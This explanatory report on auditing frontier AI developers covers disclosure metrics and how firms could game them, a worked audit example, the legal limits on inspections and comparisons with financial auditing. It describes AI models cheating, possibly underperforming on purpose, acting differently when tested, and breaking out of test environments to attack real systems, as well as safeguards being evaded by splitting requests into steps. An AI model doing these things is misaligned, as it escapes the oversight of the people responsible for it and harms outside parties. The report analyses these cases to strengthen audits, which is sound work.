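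Developers would also state in their filings whether human oversight is meaningful. Under ARI's test, people must be able to intervene before the company uses an AI system's work, and must actually do so. They must have enough information to check that the system is safe and enough time to assess its work. Review procedures must leave humans in real control of decisions. The public would see only summaries of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight. Developers could face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

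ARI would treat developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of human work AI replaced, only as a supplement. Such estimates can be unreliable. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about the risk. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

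### Can developers game the figures?

The share of computation is probably the easiest figure for a company to manipulate. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation in a quarter. Its AI agents use 5 units to think and write code, and the experiments they start use another 35. People direct the remaining 60. The company could report that autonomous work takes 5% of its computation or 40%, depending on whether it counts the experiments. If it then adds 100 units of human-led training, the 40% falls to 20%, even though the agents are doing as much as before. A regulator would need a fixed definition of autonomous work, and the total amounts as well as the percentages.

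The share of work that humans review has a different weakness. It doesn't measure how important the reviewed work is, and a glance can count as a review. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a company's code, 800 of them trivial and 200 affecting its safety systems. If employees review only the trivial changes, the company can truthfully report that humans reviewed 80%. If one employee approves 300 changes in an eight-hour day, each gets about a minute and a half.

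Companies are under pressure to cut back on human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck in writing code at Anthropic. A company might want to count checks by another AI system as review, but Anthropic's analysis suggests they would be a poor substitute. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they caused trouble.

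An auditor could ask for separate figures for high-risk changes and check how long each review took. Chan and colleagues also suggest taking random samples of AI-written work that received different levels of review and counting the defects in each. If human-reviewed work has as many serious defects as work no human reviewed, the reviews probably catch few of them. Companies may define "review" and "defect" differently, so the regulator would have to settle those definitions before comparing companies.

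Whether and when a company must file a four-day report depends on what counts as a material change and when the company "discovers" it. If only a jump of five percentage points counts, a company could let the autonomous share rise by four points every quarter, or 16 points in a year, and never file a report. Measuring the increase from the last four-day report would fix that, though a company could still avoid discovering a change by not looking for it. Auditors should check whether managers had already seen the figures on an internal dashboard.

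Bodkin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a regulator can't tell even from an honestly reported figure when automation has gone too far. They propose that auditors choose an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain how it works and why they trust it, the team would have to pause that work until somebody can. The team would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does internally, because often no one in the field can.

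Engineers' explanations of their own code would be harder to fake than a percentage, although staff could rehearse them. A team can also understand its work thoroughly and still be doing something dangerous. The explanations would work best as a check on the quarterly filings. If a company reported 90% human review but its engineers could not explain their code, it would need to account for the discrepancy.

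### One audit from start to finish

Imagine a developer called Tarn, whose model Heron went on sale on 14 March. In September, federal examiners begin a scheduled audit.

The examiners first set the scope. The audit will cover Heron, an unreleased successor that Tarn's engineers already use, and the risks of hacking and biological weapons. It will not cover emotional dependence, because the law in this example doesn't. Before running any tests, the examiners write down what they will measure and what would count as a failure. That stops them from adjusting the criteria after seeing the results, though they can still widen the audit if they find something unexpected.

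Next, the examiners request a list of every model in use, all test results, the committee minutes on Heron's release, the incident log and the computing accounts. Tarn sends nearly everything but withholds some messages between executives, claiming that they contain legal advice. The examiners agree to let Tarn's lawyers remove the advice and hand over the rest. If Tarn had refused without a good reason, the examiners would have drawn a negative conclusion from the refusal, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

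Tarn ran 40 tests before releasing Heron. Running all of them again would take too long, so the examiners pick eight at random. If Tarn had misreported five of the 40, and a re-run always exposed a false result, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 69%.

With 16 tests it would be about 94%. All eight results match Tarn's, which is encouraging, but there is still a fair chance that a few false results fell outside the sample. The examiners therefore also choose some tests that look important or suspicious.

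One of these is about hacking. In its framework, Tarn promises that its safeguards will block at least 90% of attempts to get forbidden help. Tarn had measured 94% in ordinary chat, and the examiners get 93%. Then they try Heron's coding agent, dividing each request into harmless-looking steps. The safeguards stop only 116 of 200 attempts, or 58%. Nobody at Tarn had tried this, so Tarn's files don't mention the problem and the examiners could only have found it by testing.

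The examiners then interview staff separately. They ask the head of safety to describe the last time she delayed a release, and they ask engineers what they would do if they disagreed with her. One biologist mentions that some of Heron's tests crashed shortly before its launch. This leads the examiners to trace the release decision through the records:

- On 9 March, the head of safety writes that two of the five required biology runs have crashed and that the release should wait.
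- On 12 March, the release committee approves Heron. Its minutes say that testing is "complete".
- On 14 March, Heron goes on sale.
- On 19 March, the repeated biology runs finish. Heron passes.

When the examiners run the biology test themselves, Heron passes again. They can learn only from Tarn's records that the company broke its own rule by releasing the model before knowing the result, and was lucky that Heron passed.

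The examiners send Tarn a draft with both findings, the evidence for each and the changes they think Tarn should make. Tarn replies with a message showing that the committee had seen partial biology results on 11 March. The examiners correct a sentence that said the committee had no new information, but they keep the finding because the framework required five complete runs.

Tarn also complains that few real users would break a hacking request into steps. The examiners answer that the framework makes no exception for determined attackers. Tarn then adds a monitor that looks at the steps together. The examiners test it with 200 new attempts, so that Tarn can't pass by blocking only the old ones. The monitor stops 182 of the new attempts, or 91%. The final report records the original failure, the repair and the new result.

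Tarn's repaired safeguard now keeps its promise to block 90%, so it would pass the compliance audit. But if the federal minimum were 95%, Tarn's framework would still fail the adequacy audit.

The examiners write two versions of the report. The confidential version contains the attack methods, the names and the full evidence, and goes to the regulator and Tarn's board. The public version gives the scope, what the audit left out, the assurance level, both findings and Tarn's reply. The examiners also state there whether the details withheld from the public would affect how a reader judges the conclusions.

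That last statement matters because the removed material can include most of the key evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR told readers about the removals and listed important evidence it could not discuss. A regulator with the full version could check the reasoning, much of which the public can't check.

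### When to audit, and when a finding expires

Because different parts of a company change at different speeds, Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving parts such as governance once or twice a year and using software to monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as filter settings, continuously. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger a special review. ARI would rely mainly on scheduled examinations, but an incident or a whistleblower's report could lead to an additional one "for cause".

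| Type of audit | What starts it | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | A date | Staff authority, security practices, record-keeping | The company can prepare, and problems can develop between visits |
| Event-triggered | A release, an incident, a whistleblower report or a large training run | Decisions about a particular model | Somebody must notice and report the event |
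| Continuous | Nothing; software or resident staff check all the time | Filter settings, model versions, use of computation | It can produce too many alerts, and can miss anything nobody thought to measure |

A mixture of scheduled audits, reviews at release and continuous monitoring makes sense. In Tarn's case, a scheduled audit came six months after the release, too late to prevent any harm that Heron's weak safeguards had already caused. A review at release could have found that the biology tests were unfinished before the model went on sale. Continuous monitoring would have been useful later, to check that nobody switched off the new monitor after the examiners left.

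Every finding also needs an expiry condition, because it describes a particular system at a particular time. The finding that Tarn blocks 91% of hacking attempts should lapse if Tarn changes the model, gives the coding agent new tools or alters the monitor. It should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps six months, because attackers will invent new methods even if Tarn changes nothing. The finding about what the release committee did in March will remain true, but any conclusion about how the committee works now should expire when its members or rules change.

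In May 2026, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR warned that the review did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had begun using internally more than two months earlier. Without that warning, readers could have assumed that the review's reassuring conclusion applied to Anthropic's best model.

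Companies can try to make audit findings last longer by specifying in advance which future models they will cover. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of two models would also apply to later ones within a specified scope. This avoids repeating an audit for every minor update, but someone has to check whether each new model falls within the scope, and the developer should not do this alone.

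Deciding how large a change must be to cancel a finding is difficult. Developers adjust their systems constantly, and if every adjustment cancelled a finding, no finding would last long enough to be useful. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on what should count as a material change. Until then, a reasonable approach would be to let small changes trigger a quick automatic re-test and to cancel the finding only if the result gets noticeably worse. An expired finding would mean that nobody should keep relying on the old result, not that the company had become unsafe.

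### Catastrophes only, or everyday harms too?

Tarn's examiners didn't check for emotional dependence because the imaginary law didn't cover it, and under most real proposals examiners wouldn't check for it either. ARI's five areas are weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act against their developers' wishes or escape their control. Manipulation mainly means things like foreign influence campaigns. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws leave out emergent social harms entirely, while the EU code and company policies partly cover them.

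Brundage and colleagues would include harms such as chatbot addiction and encouragement of self-harm in audits. These harms already occur, whereas many of the catastrophes that worry legislators have not happened. Auditors with access to a company's systems could also check how it responds to users in distress without starting a separate investigation. The proposal is broad, but it leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

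There are practical reasons to keep the mandatory audit narrow, at least at first. Finding out whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it requires psychologists, months-long studies and access to very private conversations. Few experts who can test a model's hacking ability can do that work. The harm also has little to do with how advanced a model is. A small company could build an addictive companion app with an old model, and an audit of frontier developers would not cover it.

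Consumer protection or health regulators may therefore be better placed to deal with emotional dependence across all chatbots, as long as one of them is responsible for it. If none is, and frontier audits leave it out, nobody checks for it. In either case, the public report should state the omission prominently, because a parent who reads that a company passed its government safety audit could easily assume that someone had checked whether its chatbot was safe for a lonely teenager.

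## How much access do auditors need, and how sure can they be?

A parent who reads that a chatbot company passed its audit also needs to know what the auditors saw and what they accepted on the company's word. To make auditors state this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers that keep their models' weights private.

### Four levels of assurance

AAL-1 describes the best outside testing done today. The auditor uses some non-public information to examine a particular system, but relies heavily on the company. For example, the auditor usually has to trust the company's statement that the model being tested is the one it sells.

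At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. The examiners in the Tarn example worked at roughly this level when they traced a release decision through memos and minutes. They could show that Tarn broke its own rule, but they assumed that nobody had forged the minutes.

At AAL-3, auditors would make fewer assumptions and verify more claims themselves. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

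| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system and limited non-public information | Most of what the company says about the system | How that system behaved under the stated conditions |
| AAL-2 | More internal information, covering the whole company | That the records are genuine and broadly complete | Whether the company's practices match its claims |
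| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with more direct checks | A few remaining assumptions | That even subtle errors are unlikely |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's evidence independently | Almost nothing that the company could falsify | That no significant deception took place |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the two higher levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

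To look for a secret training run, an auditor at AAL-2 can compare a company's records of computing use with its list of training runs, but a dishonest company could falsify both. To rule that out, the auditor would need chip or data-centre measurements that the company couldn't alter, and proof that the company wasn't using any other data centres. The auditor would also need enough staff to keep checking as the company changed its systems every day. Researchers have ideas for parts of this, but no auditor has put them together at a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund the research and early trials.

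Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit if developers bought more assurance. But the levels also limit what auditors can claim, since a firm that did an AAL-1 audit could not honestly advertise it as proof that the developer told the truth.

### What each kind of access reveals

Anyone can test a model through its public interface. The auditor sends it questions and sees the same answers a customer would, with the filters running. This costs little money, other people can repeat it, and it doesn't require the company's permission. But the auditor can't reach unreleased models, and often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

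Access to a model's internals can include its weights, the calculations inside it, and its raw reasoning, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer. Companies often hide or summarise that text. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" to decide that the results weren't misleading. An auditor who read only the reasoning could be fooled if, for example, the developer had trained the model to write reassuring reasoning.

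Auditors need access to staff and records to find out what the company itself did. For example, they can't learn from testing that a manager ignored a warning. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For a March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions.

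The four companies in METR's pilot in early 2026 gave broader access. Each let METR use the company's most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) wrote that this access let it set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also considered regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at release.

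In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers employee-level access, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received nearly the same access as Anthropic's internal risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

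With this kind of access, an auditor can search for documents that nobody thought to provide, whereas an auditor who relies on written questions learns only about things they already knew to ask about. But an evaluator who works at the company's desks and on its computers also depends on the company every day, and Abdullahi notes that this arrangement raises questions about independence.

Some audits need less access than this. An auditor may need only the public interface and a good set of questions to check how often a public chatbot gives forbidden advice. But the auditor needs a full list of agents, their permissions and the monitoring logs to check that no unmonitored agent can reach sensitive systems. Legislators could therefore base auditors' access on the claim they are checking, and let them ask for more if the first evidence is inconclusive.

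### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what material leaves their premises. Thieves could misuse a model's weights, and a description of a new training method could help a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security experts they hire to break into their systems.

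The company can run the auditor's test on its own computers while the auditor watches, so the auditor doesn't need to take the weights away. To check that nobody swaps the model during the test, the auditor can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. The fingerprint doesn't prove that customers use the same file, so the auditor would still have to check the computers that serve them.

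Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could work for millions of employee messages, but the AI might leave out the one that matters. One cleared member of the audit team could compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

Publication needs separate rules from access. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently.

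Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. She thinks discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests. More access doesn't solve this problem by itself, but it would help if a second group of experts could see the confidential evidence and publish any disagreement with the first group.

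Government examiners work under additional legal limits. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authorization. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. A law on AI audits should therefore state from the start which findings the regulator will publish.

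### When a developer refuses

If access is voluntary, a developer can end it when an auditor is close to finding something embarrassing. American legislators can make access compulsory, but the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches.

The simplest tool is an administrative subpoena, an agency's written order to produce records or testify. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court approved such demands if the agency has authority to investigate the matter, the demand isn't too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but the company can refuse and make the agency go to court to enforce it. Subpoenas suit test results, committee minutes and computing accounts. They work less well for a system that changes every day, because a court fight could easily outlast the model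 in dispute.

Inspectors usually need a warrant to enter a company's offices or data centre without its consent, but they don't necessarily need to suspect wrongdoing to get one. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court said that workplace safety inspectors could get a warrant by showing that they had chosen a business under a neutral inspection plan. A regulator could probably use the same approach to examine every large developer annually.

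The exception is for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen vehicle parts without a warrant, as a state law allowed. The Supreme Court upheld the law and set three conditions for searches like this:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work;
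- the law is regular and specific enough to replace a warrant, which means telling owners what to expect and limiting the time, place and scope of the search.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) makes it less certain that frontier AI would meet these conditions, even if Congress wrote the law carefully. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court also refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry, saying it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

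A regulator could answer that frontier AI is more like mining than like hotels. In *Patel*, the Court stressed that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare, whereas a model that can build cyberattacks plainly might. Developers would reply that their industry has almost no history of close regulation, and that the Court described the exception as narrow. They could also argue that auditors don't need surprise for most of what they examine, because records such as old committee minutes will still exist a week later as long as the law punishes anyone who destroys them.

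Congress could avoid making the whole system depend on this exception by using subpoenas for records and warrants for scheduled visits, with a judge available to settle disputes within days. It could also require developers to preserve disputed records while they object. The Court in *Patel* accepted that officers who reasonably suspected tampering could guard a register until a hearing. Congress could then reserve unannounced inspections for the few things a company could change within minutes, such as whether its monitors are running.

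These limits may still apply if the auditors are private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, although it found the tests reasonable. If a state compels a developer to open its files to a private firm, the developer might argue that the firm is searching on the state's behalf.

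### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Even an auditor with complete access can run only so many tests. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

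(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If an auditor runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. But if people use the model 10 million times a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures every day.

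| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the auditor can't establish that from the tests alone. For a minor failure, such as a badly formatted answer, 3,000 clean tests may be enough. For an attack that could shut down a hospital, a bound of 10,000 failures a day is almost useless, and the auditor needs other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the ability or that something else would stop the attack.

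Many sets of tests are also smaller than they look. An auditor might write 100 scenarios and word each one 30 ways to get 3,000 tests. If the model always treats the 30 versions alike, the auditor has only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An auditor might test only short conversations, even though 1% of real uses are long tasks in which the model controls a computer. If the model is used 10 million times a day and fails in 5% of those long tasks, it will fail in 5,000 of them a day, however many short conversations the auditor checks.

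Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) warned that this could weaken the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation in its August risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident without making the conclusion more reliable. Evidence from ordinary use, with suitable privacy protection, is therefore valuable even when an auditor has plenty of test results.

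### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, The Next Web reported. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

To make its case, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It considered severe, unknown misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

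Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They didn't have employee-level access because Anthropic had engaged them before it gave METR that access. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The researchers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

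Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

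The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who could read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even though the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk.

Opponents of regulation could correctly cite the review as independent support for Anthropic's conclusion, and supporters could just as correctly cite it as evidence that Anthropic hadn't proved its case. The reason for the conclusion matters more for the future. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic would need better evidence about its safeguards to keep the same rating.

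The review is roughly AAL-1, since the reviewers saw non-public information but relied almost entirely on Anthropic's account. METR's November assessment of automated research was much deeper. METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data, which let it base its judgment on more than Anthropic's own argument, though uncertainty remained.

### Auditing the connections between systems

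An auditor who tests a model and inspects a computer network separately can miss what happens when someone connects them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed research on "system integration audits", which examine how an AI system's parts work with one another, with their surroundings and with other systems.

They searched six databases in November 2024 and found 4,182 documents, then added 77 from their own collection. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, three reviewers screened titles and abstracts. Two had to agree before a document went forward, and all three discussed any dispute. The reviewers agreed on 82% of the first 50 documents. From the full set, they kept 58 for detailed analysis.

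Interest was growing, and more of the 58 documents came from 2024 than from any other year, at 29.3%. But 65.5% of the documents proposed or described an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Only 29.3% concerned general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI, while 34.5% concerned healthcare. Davis and colleagues also found large gaps between these audits and traditional expectations such as independence. Auditors' access to information and resources strongly influenced how they designed their audits.

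These figures cover research published up to late 2024, so they don't include METR's later work inside frontier developers. The reviewers also excluded documents in languages other than English, engineering standards from two major bodies, and evaluations that didn't mention auditing. Still, auditors who plan their work around the information they can get may report carefully on the model but omit the network it runs on, which turned out to matter a great deal in 2026.

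### Which audits would have caught the 2026 incidents?

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that officials were surprised when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. An auditor using OpenAI's public products could not have found the problem, because it arose during internal testing. A compliance audit would probably have missed it too, because OpenAI's monitoring plan had gaps.

An AAL-2 audit would have had a better chance, because the auditor could have compared a list of all test runs with the runs that OpenAI monitored and asked why some were unmonitored. A separate attempt to break out of the test environment might have exposed the weakness. But the models may have used a route that no human tester would have tried, so OpenAI also needed monitors that could stop an escape in progress.

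Anthropic's incidents happened after a misunderstanding with its testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. An unreleased research model also attacked outside systems.

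The failure was in the connection between systems, and someone could have found it without knowing anything about Claude. An inspector or a simple program could have tried to open an outside website from inside the environment before each test. If the page loaded, the test should not have started. But the auditor would have needed authority to inspect the partner's work as well as Anthropic's, because the same partner had built every evaluation involved.

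Reading a random sample of transcripts would have been a poor way to find these incidents. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts. If each of the four incidents had filled one of them, an auditor who read 3,000 at random would have had about a one in 40,000 chance of seeing any of the incidents. Searching for signs of internet access is much more efficient. Anthropic's second search did this and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

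Anthropic's first search had a gap that hid an incident with an early version of Opus 4.6. An auditor could have caught the gap by comparing the partner's list of completed tests with the list of transcripts Anthropic had searched. The auditor could also have planted 100 realistic examples of break-ins among the transcripts. If the search found all 100, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 3% on the share of break-ins it missed, provided the planted examples resembled the real ones.

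Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic noted that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so checking for an accidental connection would not have helped. An audit of Anthropic would not normally have covered the institute's controls either. The institute needed a monitor that could stop the model before it contacted anyone outside the test. Evaluators who receive powerful models without the usual safeguards should have to pass security checks of their own.

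Anthropic has since built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal evaluations for similar problems and found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none that had let them compromise outside systems. An auditor should test the system with new escape attempts and check that it runs in partners' environments as well as Anthropic's own.

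Outside access would also have helped settle why the models behaved as they did. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says it later retreated from that explanation. By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

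Anthropic then edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. Anthropic reported that the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. The company stressed that the models had stayed within their assigned exercises, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide what they did. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An auditor with the transcripts and the model could test that claim by repeating the experiment with other edits and other tasks.

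## What do financial audits and bank supervision show?

Financial auditors also work from samples and rely heavily on the company's own records. They have done so for more than a century, and federal examiners have visited American banks since the 1860s. Unlike frontier AI auditing, both systems have had time to fail and to change afterwards.

### What an audit of accounts promises

A company's managers prepare its accounts under accounting standards, which define, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. The outside firm that checks the accounts follows separate auditing standards, such as rules on when to ask a bank directly how much money the company holds. An auditor can follow every auditing standard and still approve accounts that give a poor picture of the company, if the accounting standards allow it.

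Auditors look only for material errors, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Many start from a rule of thumb of 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company earning $200 million they would worry about errors that add up to $10 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, warned in 1999 that the percentage is only a starting point. A much smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or conceals a crime.

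The auditor then gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. This is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because auditors check only some transactions and skilled forgers can fool them.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of American public companies must also assess internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts. At larger companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. Suppose a company requires two people to approve any payment above $50,000. The auditor considers whether the rule would work if everyone followed it, then checks a sample of these payments for the second approval. If a faulty control creates a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, the auditor must report a "material weakness", even if this year's accounts are correct.

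The examiners at Tarn, the imaginary AI developer, reached a similar finding when they faulted its release decision even though the model later passed.

### What changed after Enron

Enron, an energy trading company in Texas, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so an Andersen partner who challenged the accounts put both fees at risk. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the firm had stopped auditing years earlier.

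American audit firms had mostly regulated themselves until then, partly by reviewing one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the time Enron collapsed.

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley about a month after WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to billions of dollars of false accounting. The act banned auditors from selling many other services, such as bookkeeping and financial system design, to the companies they audit. It required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years and gave the job of hiring the auditor to independent directors instead of managers. The company still pays the auditor, and researchers have since tested the effect of this conflict of interest in an experiment.

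The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards and inspects and disciplines auditors. The board inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains that inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, and that the firm has no say in the selection. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the people who did the audit. The firm can answer each criticism in writing before the board decides what to publish.

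The PCAOB at first keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's general quality control confidential. If the firm hasn't dealt with them within 12 months, the board publishes them, as it did on 1 September with parts of two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). An AI regulator could easily copy this approach, which gives a company time to fix a weakness before outsiders hear of it and a good reason to do so.

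### The latest deficiency rates

The board's most serious finding, Part I.A, means the auditor signed its opinion without gathering enough suitable evidence to support it. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one such finding. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the results of 780 inspections at 143 firms. The table shows them alongside the board's earlier figures.

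| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| The six largest US firms | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |

Inspectors favour risky audits, so these figures don't show that 23% of all audits were deficient, let alone that 23% of American companies published false accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a body that represents audit firms, reports that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That total matches the number of audits inspected at the six largest firms, and the results for each firm in Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) imply that about 39 of the 312 were deficient.

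So nearly all the deficient audits were of accounts that have not had to be corrected. Those accounts may still contain errors, because a company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error, and a deficient audit is less likely to find one. An auditor who skips a check is usually not caught, because most companies do have the money they claim.

It is hard to tell whether audits improved as much as the rates suggest. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that audits improved this much. It estimates a 1 in 6,000 chance of EY's improvement being luck, so something must have changed, but that could have been the inspectors. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for the Big Four, about twice the actual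 one. The board dated its report on EY 22 July, two months after its reports on Deloitte and KPMG (21 May). The post suggests that EY may have persuaded the board to drop some findings in that time, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

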